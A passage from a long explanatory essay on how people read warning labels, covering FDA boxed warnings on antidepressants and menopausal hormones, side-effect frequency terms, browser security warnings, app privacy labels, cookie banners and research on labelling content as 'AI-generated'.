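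Readers may also remember warnings that were never in the box. Pies notes that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that the box on common antidepressants warned of "suicidal, homicidal behavior", although the box doesn't mention homicide.

The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, especially in the first months. Suppose a doctor prescribes less instead, treating 70 depressed teenagers when she would have treated 100. The 30 she leaves out avoid about 0.6 cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour between them by the FDA's figures, or about 0.2 by Bridge's. But all 30 lose whatever good the drug would have done, unless they get another treatment. Whether the box helped therefore depends largely on whether doctors watched patients more closely or prescribed less.

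### What happened to care and to suicides

In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) looked for research on what happened after the warnings. They found 34 studies and kept the 11 that met their design criteria for reducing bias. Only one had measured whether doctors monitored patients for suicidal thoughts, and it found no evidence that monitoring increased. Several found that young people got less care. Visits to doctors for depression fell by 20–40% and antidepressant use by 20–50%, according to The Hospitalist. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers use as a proxy for suicide attempts, then rose markedly, as did suicide deaths.

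*Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (Psychiatric News, 2020) reports the death rates from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

| Suicide deaths per 100,000 people a year | 1990 | 2002 | 2005 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 10–19 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Ages 20–24 | 15.1 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 17.0 |

The rates hardly changed between 2002 and 2005, when the FDA issued its first warning and the box took effect. The researchers' case depends on the earlier decline. If the rate for ages 10–19 had kept falling in a straight line, it would have been about 3.7 in 2005, so the actual rate of 4.4 was already above the trend. But the same line would give 1.5 by 2017, which few people would have predicted, so the comparison becomes less reliable with each year. Most of the rise also came well after the warnings, which leaves time for other causes.

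### The dispute over cause

Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, argue that the trials justified the boxed warning on antidepressants and that the studies blaming it for suicides are weak. Many of those studies are "ecological", meaning that they compare rates across a whole population and don't follow individuals. Antidepressant use can fall in a population while suicides rise, even if the people who died were not the ones who went without treatment. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* makes a similar criticism of a well-known study that linked a 22% fall in prescriptions to a rise in youth suicide. Spielmans and colleagues add that when prescriptions to young Americans later rose again, suicides rose too, the opposite of what we would expect if too little medication were the main cause. That comparison is also ecological, so it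 can't show that the drugs did harm.

Studies that follow individual patients avoid this problem but have another. Doctors give antidepressants to the patients who are most unwell, so people on the drugs may have more suicidal thoughts because they were already worse. A Swedish study of medical records found that the risk was highest in the month before patients started the medicine. Pies reviewed 13 studies, most of them based on individual patients, and concluded that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides in younger people. This is a reason to doubt that the drugs cause suicides among young people, but it is not evidence that the boxed warning causes them.

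In a statement quoted by Patient Care Online (2024), Soumerai argued against coincidence, saying that the drop in treatment and the rise in suicide were sudden, simultaneous and consistent across 14 years of research. To explain the pattern, Soumerai and colleagues propose that the warnings and exaggerated media coverage frightened parents and doctors and stigmatized treatment. They are more cautious about monitoring, because only one study measured it.

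The evidence that the warnings reduced care is fairly strong, because a large fall soon followed them and appeared in visits and diagnoses as well as prescriptions. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and the rise in deaths probably had several causes. These studies also can't separate the effect of the box from that of the news coverage. A plain warning further down the label might have caused much less alarm, or newspapers might have reported it just as dramatically.

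Some people accept both sides' main points. Two researchers commenting on *Duty to Warn* agree that doctors have a duty to warn, but stress that the FDA never meant to discourage appropriate prescribing. They ask for better training for everyone who prescribes the drugs. John Campo, a child psychiatrist quoted by The Hospitalist, thinks the risk is small but real and wishes the warnings had been "more mundane and less dramatic".

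Soumerai and colleagues want the FDA to move the warning out of the box and into the ordinary list, or perhaps remove it. The agency would not comment on their review and has left the box in place. The government has turned its attention to overuse, and in May 2026 HHS (2026), the department that includes the FDA, announced a plan to curb psychiatric overprescribing, especially to children. The Medical Letter reports that the FDA has been willing to withdraw a different warning about suicidal thoughts, which three newer weight-loss drugs, including Wegovy, carried because older weight-loss drugs did.

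On 15 October 2026 Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced that antidepressant leaflets would get a new boxed warning directing patients to the information on suicidal thoughts and behaviours. It also expects companies to put a card in or on the packet about when and how to get help, and plans to introduce a separate leaflet on benefits and risks in 2027. The regulator stressed that it did not want to discourage use, but neither did the FDA. The British box does at least point readers to longer information.

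### One box for every hormone and every age

Menopausal hormone therapy replaces estrogen, which falls at menopause, to relieve symptoms such as hot flashes. In the 1990s many American women took it partly because they hoped it would prevent heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative, a federally funded research programme, tested this in two trials of women aged 50 to 79. Investigators stopped the trial of estrogen with progestin in 2002 because breast cancer had increased, and the trial of estrogen alone in 2004 because strokes had increased. Related studies found more cases of probable dementia among treated women aged 65 to 79. From 2003 the FDA added these risks to the labels of all menopausal estrogen products, eventually in a boxed warning.

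The women in the trials were 63 on average, but bothersome hot flashes usually start between 45 and 55, as the FDA (2025) acknowledged when it decided to change the labels. A reanalysis published in September 2025 found no increase in heart problems among women in their 50s who took estrogen-based drugs, unclear results for those in their 60s, and an increase among those in their 70s. The boxed warning also covered vaginal creams and tablets, which release very little estrogen into the blood. So a 52-year-old using a vaginal cream and a 74-year-old taking a daily pill saw the same warning about strokes and dementia. JoAnn Manson, a Harvard physician, called the box "one size fits all" and blamed it for scaring everyone away.

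The FDA thinks the boxed warning on estrogen products left many women untreated. About 41 million American women were aged 45 to 64 in 2020, and in one international survey 34% of women that age had moderate to severe hot flashes and night sweats. That suggests about 14 million American women had these symptoms, but only about 2 million received a prescription for estrogen pills, patches or similar products. Some of these women have had breast cancer or blood clots and should avoid the drugs, and others may not want them, so the gap does not measure the warning's effect.

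In November 2025 the FDA asked companies to remove warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning on menopause hormone drugs. The warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer stay further down the labels of pills and patches, while the dementia warning is removed altogether. Products that deliver estrogen alone to the whole body keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining. Labels for pills and patches also gain trial results for women in their 50s and advice to consider starting before 60 or within ten years of menopause. The FDA approved the first six new labels in February 2026 and three more, all for patches, on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

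Critics object first to how the FDA made its decision. Instead of convening a formal advisory committee, it held a panel in July 2025 that Adriane Fugh-Berman, a pharmacologist at Georgetown University, described to Michigan Public (2025) as "theater". In *Outrage of the Month*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, Zeldes and Steinbrook (2026) quote nine former members of the board that monitored the original trials, who said that every panelist argued for removing the boxes. Zeldes and Steinbrook also complain that the FDA had not published its review of the evidence by late February.

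Officials also exaggerated the benefits of hormones. Kennedy and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, pointed to lower rates of heart disease and Alzheimer's disease among women who take them. Nanette Santoro, a lead researcher on the Women's Health Initiative, welcomed the label change but said that the evidence does not really support those benefits. Women who hear that a frightening warning was wrong may easily conclude that the drug has benefits nobody has shown.

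Removing the box is easiest to justify for vaginal products, because the old warning described the risks of a different kind of treatment. For pills and patches, the new labels are more informative to anyone who reads them to the end, but a 72-year-old woman starting a combined pill now gets no boxed warning, just like a 52-year-old. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, worries that women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers will overlook the risk. A box with different advice by age and product would have addressed much of the criticism on both sides, and Public Citizen says it is open to targeted updates.

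Demand for patches has risen so much that manufacturers now make twice as many as a year earlier. Urology Times (2026) reports that the FDA partly credits the label changes. Here too, publicity accompanied the label change, so we can't tell how many women responded to the removal of the boxed warning and how many to the health secretary.

### What patients think "common" means

Below any box comes the list of side effects. European and British leaflets sort them by frequency, using words that regulators have defined exactly.

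| Word | Official meaning | Cases among 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | 1,000 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 100 to 999 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 99 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 9 |
| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 |

This five-level system is much more detailed than a boxed warning. But it works only if patients know the definitions, and in ordinary speech "common" suggests a much higher frequency than 1–10%. California's cancer warnings had the same problem with the word "known".

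Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, tested two ways of describing side effects on 120 heart patients taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Some read that constipation was a "common" side effect or that pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, was a "rare" one. Others read the percentages instead.

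| Side effect | True rate | Average estimate after the word | Average estimate after the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | 18% | 2.1% |

Patients who read that constipation was "common" gave estimates about 14 times too high, and those who read that pancreatitis was "rare" gave estimates 450 times too high. They also thought worse of the medicine than patients who read percentages. The percentages helped a great deal, but even patients who read "0.04%" gave an average estimate about 50 times too high. A few very high guesses can pull an average up, so the typical patient was probably less wrong than these figures suggest. Büchter and colleagues (2014) pooled similar experiments in *Words or numbers?* and also found that people expected side effects to be more frequent when they read words than when they read numbers.

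Labels can give both a word and a number, and European regulators recommend phrases such as "common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people". Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) found that this kind of wording increases perceived risk compared with the number alone. Readers seem to keep the everyday meaning of "common" in mind even when the definition is next to it. "Up to 1 in 10" is also coarse, because it covers side effects that affect 2% of patients as well as those that affect 9%.

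Under European rules, a side-effect list should give the rate among people who took the drug, without subtracting the rate among people who took a placebo. In the FDA's antidepressant trials, 4% of young patients on the drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. That rate would count as "common", but about half of those cases would have occurred on a placebo too.

### Five letters that looked like grades

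For more than three decades, American labels graded drugs for use in pregnancy with one of five letters.

| Letter | What it meant |
|---|---|
| A | Good studies in pregnant women found no risk to the fetus |
| B | Animal studies found no risk and there were no good human studies, or human studies did not confirm harm seen in animals |
| C | Animal studies found harm and there were no good human studies, or there were no studies at all |
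| D | There was evidence of harm to human fetuses, but the benefits might justify the drug |
| X | There was evidence of harm in animals or people, and the risk clearly outweighed any benefit |

The letter definitions combined the strength of the evidence, the danger to the fetus and the benefit to the mother, but many doctors and patients read the letters as a scale from safest to most dangerous. An unstudied drug got a C, so it looked safer than a D drug with a small, well-measured risk. A woman who switched from the D drug to the C drug might have exchanged a small risk for a large unknown one.

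Drugs with the same letter could also carry very different risks. Isotretinoin, an acne medicine, got an X because it often causes severe birth defects. Contraceptive pills also got an X, although studies had found no increase in birth defects among women who took them by accident in early pregnancy. Because contraception has no benefit during pregnancy, any suspected risk was enough for an X. A woman who learned she had conceived while on the pill could look up the letter and be needlessly terrified.

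The FDA decided in 2014 to drop the letters, and labels began to change in June 2015. The replacement is a written summary of the risk, with the data behind it and advice for doctors. For comparison, it also gives the rates in the general American population, where 2–4% of recognised pregnancies involve a major birth defect and 15–20% end in miscarriage. The new format takes longer to read than the letter codes, which doctors could check in seconds.

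The question of format has come up again with antidepressants. At an FDA panel in July 2025, Adam Urato, a specialist in high-risk pregnancies, called for a boxed warning about complications for mother and fetus, according to RAPS's *FDA panel debates label change on SSRI use during pregnancy*. If the FDA agreed, a pregnant patient with depression would see a yes-or-no warning above the longer summary that replaced the letter categories.

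## What do people learn from browser warnings, cookie banners and privacy labels?

Patients usually see a boxed warning when they start a new drug, but web users see security and privacy notices every day, so repetition matters much more here. Many of these notices are also as coarse as a cancer label. Two sites can show the same cookie banner even though one only stores your shopping basket and the other shares your browsing with hundreds of advertising companies.

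### How people stop noticing

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain why people habituate to warnings. A person who sees a warning for the first time forms a mental model of it, and the brain automatically compares the next warning with that model. If the two look alike, the person pays less attention and relies on memory. The model fades when the person doesn't see the warning for a while, so attention partly recovers.

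In one study, researchers scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell during the week and recovered only partly overnight. In a second experiment, people installing apps on their phones over three weeks heeded warnings about privacy permissions less and less. Both declines were smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which people habituated very quickly, with the time they spent on a message falling from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

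People can become less attentive to a warning even if they rarely see it. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which people who had become used to frequent ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings they had never seen before. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked or worked differently from the notifications. A company that adds another harmless pop-up may therefore make other companies' serious warnings less effective.

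Habituation needs only repetition, but people also learn from what happens after a warning, and usually nothing bad happens. Browsers warn when they can't confirm that a connection is private, which may mean that someone is intercepting it or only that the site's owner has misconfigured the site. Suppose an attacker intercepts 10 of every million connections, and the browser detects all 10 but also warns about 1 in 1,000 of the safe connections. It would give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its warnings (10 ÷ 1,010) would be real. Someone who saw one warning a month would meet a real one about once in eight years, and might not notice the harm even then.

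The warning is still informative, because it raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. But ignoring it can be sensible. If an attack would take the user ten hours to deal with, a 1% chance of one is as bad as losing six minutes, and she might lose more than that by giving up on the site. On a well-run bank's site, where perhaps only 1 in 100,000 safe connections triggers a false alarm, the same warning would mean a 50% chance of an attack.

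### What people do when a browser warns them

In the early 2010s, many security experts thought that users ignored warnings altogether. In laboratory studies of browser warnings about connections, often more than half of the participants clicked through to the site. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested this belief by measuring how often people clicked through more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using data from people who shared their browser usage. The study covered full-page warnings about three problems: malicious software on a site, phishing (a site posing as another to steal information), and connections the browser could not verify.

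| Share who clicked through, 2013 | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. The laboratory studies may have exaggerated how often people ignore warnings, since in one of them 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

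People heeded malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct, more often than connection warnings, many of which were false alarms. They may have learned which warnings to trust, but the warnings also differed in wording and appearance, so accuracy may not be the reason.

Chrome's 70% click-through rate reflects how the browser handled warnings as well as how careful its users were. Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a faulty site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Someone who left one faulty site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also refused to let people through to some important sites, so warnings they would probably have heeded weren't counted. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

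The study also found signs of habituation. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of connection error 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a rarer error, 57% clicked through and took longer to decide. But surprise may also explain the difference, because a certificate usually expires on a site that used to work. Chrome users rarely looked for more detail, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6% of warnings.

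### Safer choices without better understanding

Google then redesigned Chrome's connection warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to avoid it. They replaced technical language about certificates with the heading "Your connection is not private" and a short sentence warning that attackers might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They made the button for leaving the site bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

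The researchers asked people whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email, which was correct, or might give the computer malware. People who read the new text answered correctly 49% of the time and those who read the old text 38%, when guessing would have got 50%. Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored a warning on Bank of America's site. Only 18% of people who read the new text chose bank statements, while 65% chose every option, including documents on their own computer. Everyone in the study saw a warning, so it can't show whether the warnings caused these mistakes or only failed to correct them.

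People had some understanding of false alarms. They rated an attack as more likely when the warning appeared on a banking site than on a film site, which is correct because banks seldom misconfigure their sites.

In a field experiment, 31% of people heeded the old warning, 32% heeded the new text in the old design, and 58% heeded the new text in the new design. After Chrome adopted the new version, the share among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. Habituation may have been slight because most people saw no more than one of these warnings a month.

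The redesign succeeded in changing what people did, but it did little to improve what they believed. Whether it made people better off depends on how many of the warnings flagged real attacks, which the researchers couldn't measure. In the invented example, a 25-point rise in the share who leave would protect two or three more of the 10 people under attack and turn about 250 more people away from safe sites. That is worthwhile if an attack is at least 100 times as bad as an unnecessary detour.

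### From a lock to a warning

For decades, browsers showed a small lock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that nobody in between can read or alter the data. The lock was a true yes-or-no label, though an assurance rather than a warning, and people misread it as a sign that the site was trustworthy. A criminal's fake bank site can also use HTTPS, so the lock could correctly indicate an encrypted connection while a visitor sent the criminal a password.

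von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users about the lock. When asked what it meant, 74% chose "the website is secure", 70% chose that the connection was secure, and 51% chose that it was safe to enter data. Only 11% expected a secure connection and nothing more. The 11% figure makes the misunderstanding look worse than it may be, since some people who ticked "the website is secure" may have meant only the connection. But the 51% who thought it safe to enter data had drawn a false inference that could cost them money.

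Participants also judged a mock online shop. When the address bar showed a lock, 74% said they would probably go ahead with an order, compared with 50% when the lock was missing and the shop was otherwise the same. Some took the missing lock as a reason for distrust, and one wrote that the site "isn't trustworthy because there isn't a lock symbol before the URL." But this was a survey, and people who are asked about trustworthiness probably look harder at the address bar than they do when shopping.

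The browser's lock icon, which marked sites that used HTTPS, once helped people tell sites apart. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS. By 2023, more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used it, and so did nearly all phishing sites, according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). People learn almost nothing from a label that appears on almost everything, as with cancer warnings that companies print to avoid lawsuits. In September 2023, Chrome replaced the lock with a neutral settings icon and kept its "Not Secure" label for sites without HTTPS.

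That label had its own weakness, because it appeared only after the browser had connected. In October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that Chrome now asks every user's permission before it connects to a public site without HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) calculated that warning about every unencrypted connection would interrupt about 1 in 50 page visits. To keep the question rare, Chrome doesn't ask about private addresses, such as those of home routers, where an attacker would have to be on the same network, and it doesn't ask again about a site unless the user has stayed away for at least two weeks. As a result, nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more, according to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*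 (Pogorelec, 2026).

Most people who continue to an unencrypted site won't be harmed, so this warning is still about a hazard rather than a likely outcome. The designers reduced habituation by showing it less often, but people who see it still can't tell how likely an attack is.

### The words "privacy policy"

People also misunderstand the term "privacy policy". It sounds like a promise, but the document only describes what a company does with personal data, which may include selling it. In a 2003 survey led by the communication scholar Joseph Turow, 57% of American adults who used the internet at home believed that a site with a privacy policy would not share their information with other sites or companies. In a 2014 Pew Research Center quiz, 52% of American internet users thought that a company with a privacy policy kept everything it collected confidential.

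The two surveys used different questions, so they don't show a trend, but in both, about half or more of the respondents mistook a true label for a guarantee. This mistake makes people less careful, unlike that of shoppers who take a cancer warning too seriously. Reading the privacy policy would correct the mistake, but few people have the time. The privacy researchers Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading the policy of every site a person visited would take more than 200 hours a year.

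### Nutrition labels for apps

A short label should help people who won't read a privacy policy. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for each app in its store. The label separates data used to track you, data linked to you and data not linked to you. Google followed with a "Data safety" section in 2022.

Unlike the food labels they imitate, privacy labels contain no quantities. An app that records your location once and an app that records it every minute can both list "Location" under data linked to you. A reader who taps for details finds broad purposes such as "analytics", but not how long the company keeps the data or who receives them. The labels' definitions also exclude some uses of data. Apple counts targeted advertising as tracking when it combines data from different companies, so a large company that targets advertisements using only data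 from its own apps does not have to list this as tracking. Google's definition of sharing leaves out transfers to firms that process data on the developer's behalf.

The labels are often wrong as well, because developers fill them in themselves. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), by Konrad Kollnig and colleagues, examined 1,759 iPhone apps. About 80% of the apps labelled as collecting no data contained at least one software library used for tracking, compared with about 93% of those labelled as collecting some. A library can be present without being active, but about two-thirds of the "no data" apps contacted a known tracking company when first opened. In 2023, the Mozilla Foundation compared Google's labels with the privacy policies of 40 popular apps and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them.

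Some developers probably mislead on purpose, but others misunderstand the privacy label form. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University watched 12 iPhone developers fill it in, they found both over-reporting and under-reporting of the data the apps collected. So a privacy-conscious person who compares two apps may choose the one with the less honest developer.

*How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022) reports interviews with 24 ordinary iPhone users, who were confused by the labels' structure and unfamiliar terms and couldn't connect the labels with the phone's privacy settings. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are. Someone who understands the label can still use it to rule out an app whose label discloses tracking, since developers have little reason to report tracking they don't do.

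### Cookie banners

European law requires websites to get visitors' consent before storing most kinds of cookies on their devices. Cookies are small files that can be used to recognise a visitor. The resulting consent banners are supposed to inform people and give them a choice, but the banner's design largely determines what they choose.

In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues tested cookie banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German online shop. Visitors were more likely to accept tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they could choose by category or company. When the boxes were unticked by default, fewer than 0.1% of visitors agreed to all the third-party uses. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Only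 11.8% of the banners they examined on popular British sites met minimum legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept.

Many cookie banners use the same techniques as Chrome's redesigned warning, with a bright button for one choice and an inconspicuous link for the other, but they steer people towards the choice that benefits the site. Both designs changed people's behaviour far more than they could have changed their understanding. A high consent rate is therefore poor evidence that people know about tracking and accept it.

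The European Commission acknowledged the problem in November 2025, when it proposed new cookie rules in its Digital Omnibus package. Sites would have to let people refuse with a single click, and could not ask again for at least six months if they did. Browsers would eventually send people's choices to sites automatically. Some low-risk uses, such as counting a site's own visitors, would no longer need consent. Like Chrome's limits on its warnings, these rules would save people's attention for cases that matter more. They would also remove most of the information from the screen, but little would be lost if few people were learning from it.

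### Is privacy law "a bad education"?

In *A Bad Education* (University of Illinois Law Review, 2017), the law professors Jane Bambauer, Jonathan Loe and Alex Winkelman argue that American privacy law, which relies mainly on mandatory disclosure, teaches consumers badly. They consider a disclosure valuable if it tells people something that matters to their decision without making them overreact. It is wasteful if it changes nothing, and harmful if it makes people judge costs and benefits less accurately.

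The researchers first tested the theory in experiments with disclosures about health risks, moral concerns and pseudoscience, then applied it to four practices that invade privacy. The disclosures that regulators require were mostly wasteful, and some could cause overreaction. They warn that the reasoning behind privacy law would also justify compulsory labels for genetically modified food, animal testing and anything else that provokes a strong response.

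There is strong evidence that privacy disclosures are wasteful. People seldom read policies, app labels are unreliable, and responses to cookie banners mostly reflect the banners' design. Better writing doesn't seem to be enough to fix this. Omri Ben-Shahar tested the recommended ways of making privacy disclosures clearer and found that they changed neither what people did nor what they understood, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*.

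The evidence for overreaction is weaker. People who think that a privacy policy protects their data, or that a lock makes a shop honest, are too relaxed. The survey respondents who abandoned the mock shop when the lock disappeared overreacted to a missing assurance, not to a disclosure. Overreaction to a privacy notice is also harder to identify than overreaction to a cancer warning. We can compare a shopper's fear of the herbal tea with a risk of 1 in 100,000, but nobody has a similar figure for the harm from an advertising company having a record of where you sleep. Some people also object to being watched whether or not it harms them, and a notice can help them as a label helps shoppers who object to genetic modification on moral grounds.

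The argument from consumer education also leaves out the effect on companies. The share of Chrome page visits that used HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and during that time Chrome began to label unencrypted sites "Not Secure". Free certificates made the switch easier, so the label doesn't explain the whole increase, but site owners had a reason to remove it even if few visitors understood it. Privacy policies can also be useful to people who never read them, because the Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that breaks its published promises. That protection is limited to what the policy promises, and companies write their own policies.

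## What do people conclude from the label "AI-generated"?

The browser lock accurately described a connection, but many people took it as a judgement of the website. The label "AI-generated" can be misread in a similar way. It means that software produced some or all of a picture, video or text, but readers may think it means the content is false.

The share of an item that AI made doesn't determine whether the item misleads. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested labels on a set of images that included one of the climate activist Greta Thunberg holding a sign with an obscene slogan about Israel. The photograph was real, but someone had altered the sign, which originally read "Free Palestine". Replacing those two words was enough to make the picture false. In contrast, some news sites illustrate ordinary articles with pictures made entirely by AI instead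 of stock photographs, and those articles may be entirely accurate.

The label "AI-generated" is a coarse measure of how much AI did, since it covers everything from a touched-up sky to an invented riot. It doesn't indicate whether the content is true.

### Readers assume that AI did everything

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 1,976 Americans 16 news headlines that looked like Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true. Journalists or other people wrote half, and ChatGPT wrote the rest from the same kinds of story. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they were to share it, from 1 to 6.

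Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines slightly more accurate than the human versions, by 0.23 points. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, which roughly cancelled the advantage. It affected true and false headlines about equally, so it didn't help people tell them apart. Headlines written by people lost a similar amount when the researchers put the label on them. Still, readers didn't treat the label as a synonym for "false", since a "False" label lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.56 points, about three times as much as the AI label did.

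In a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, the researchers told some participants what the label meant.

| What participants read about "AI-generated" | Effect of the label on ratings |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 points lower |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | 0.08 points lower |
| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | No significant change |
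| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved the style | No significant change |

People who saw the label without an explanation reacted like people who believed that AI had done everything. When asked directly, they agreed most strongly that the label meant AI had written the whole article. This is usually wrong at large news organisations, where journalists mostly use AI under supervision. A newspaper that labelled a story because AI had tidied its sentences would mislead readers about how the newspaper works, even though the label was true.

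Milder wording can limit how much a label lowers an article's credibility. In *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), Merle, Schneider and Krueger gave 415 Americans a short article about a clothing trend, labelled "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated". Some saw it as a story from the news agency Reuters and others as a post on a marketing company's blog. Participants rated how believable, accurate and authentic the article was on a 7-point scale, and the average ratings were 5.03 for "influenced", 4.41 for "assisted" and 3.85 for "generated". The label did not significantly change how much people trusted the publisher. People who considered themselves skilled with AI did not react differently to the label, although the researchers had expected such skill to matter more, according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*.

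The gap between "influenced" and "generated" is far larger than the effects that Altay and Gilardi found, but the designs differ. In the experiment comparing these two labels, every article carried a footnote explaining the terms, and the researchers excluded the roughly one in ten people who couldn't remember which label they had seen. No group saw the article without a label, so we can't tell whether "influenced" lowered the article's credibility or even raised it. Still, the experiment shows that readers distinguish degrees of AI involvement when a publisher names and explains them.

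Doubt about a message can also make people learn less from it. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Those who learned at the outset that AI had produced the message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information. Not disclosing AI's role is also risky for a health agency, because people who found out afterwards trusted the agency much less.

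### When the picture and the claim disagree

If people used the label only to judge where a picture came from, it wouldn't affect whether they believed the claim posted with it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 social media posts, six for each combination of real or AI-generated picture and true or false claim. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-generated" on every AI picture, and a third saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

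| Post | Correct label | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| AI picture, false claim | "AI-generated" | Rose from 82.1% to 84.9% |
| AI picture, true claim | "AI-generated" | Fell |
| Real photograph, false claim | None | Fell |
| Real photograph, true claim | None | No significant change |

The labels helped 28 more people in every 1,000 recognise a false claim with an AI picture, the kind of post that lawmakers worry about most. But they also made people doubt true claims with AI pictures and believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones. They believed 41% of the true posts, compared with 43% among people who saw no labels, and both groups believed 28% of the false ones.

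The labels' effect on false claims with real photographs probably matters more than their effect on true claims with realistic AI pictures, because posts of the second kind are still rare. The researchers couldn't find six of them, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts. These made up a quarter of all posts in the experiment, which probably exaggerates the harm. False claims with real photographs are common. People have long passed off an old picture of one event as a new picture of another, and such pictures correctly get no AI label. Readers may have taken the missing label as a sign that the claim was true. The researchers also suggest that the labels may have made people watch for AI fakes and forget about the older kind.

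Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found a stranger result in China. They had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated known rumours. Each of the 433 participants saw all eight, and the survey software randomly chose which ones carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

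Participants rated the credibility of health advice posts from 1 to 5. By the model's estimates, the notice, though accurate, lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by 0.71. Without it, people rated the true posts 0.84 points above the false ones. With it, they no longer rated the true posts as more credible, and the false posts scored slightly higher, though the difference was not significant.

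Lin and Zhang suggest that Chinese readers tend to see AI as objective, which lends authority to rumours that sound factual, but also as cold, which makes them value its explanations less. The red notice may also have just made people less sure of their judgments. The researchers had chosen true posts that a test group found credible and false posts that it found doubtful, so less certainty could pull both sets of ratings towards the middle. The experiment used only eight posts, and no other study here found that a label made false content more credible. But we can't assume that readers everywhere treat "AI" as a reason for doubt.

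### Pictures without a label

Platforms will never find every AI picture, so what people conclude from a missing label matters. The question first came up with fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false news headlines and left others without one. People believed the headlines with warnings less, and they believed the remaining headlines slightly more, including the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, headlines with a warning lost 3.2 points in the first experiment and the others gained 1.1. This gain, the *implied truth effect*, probably occurs because readers who see warnings on some headlines assume that fact-checkers have looked at the others and found nothing wrong.

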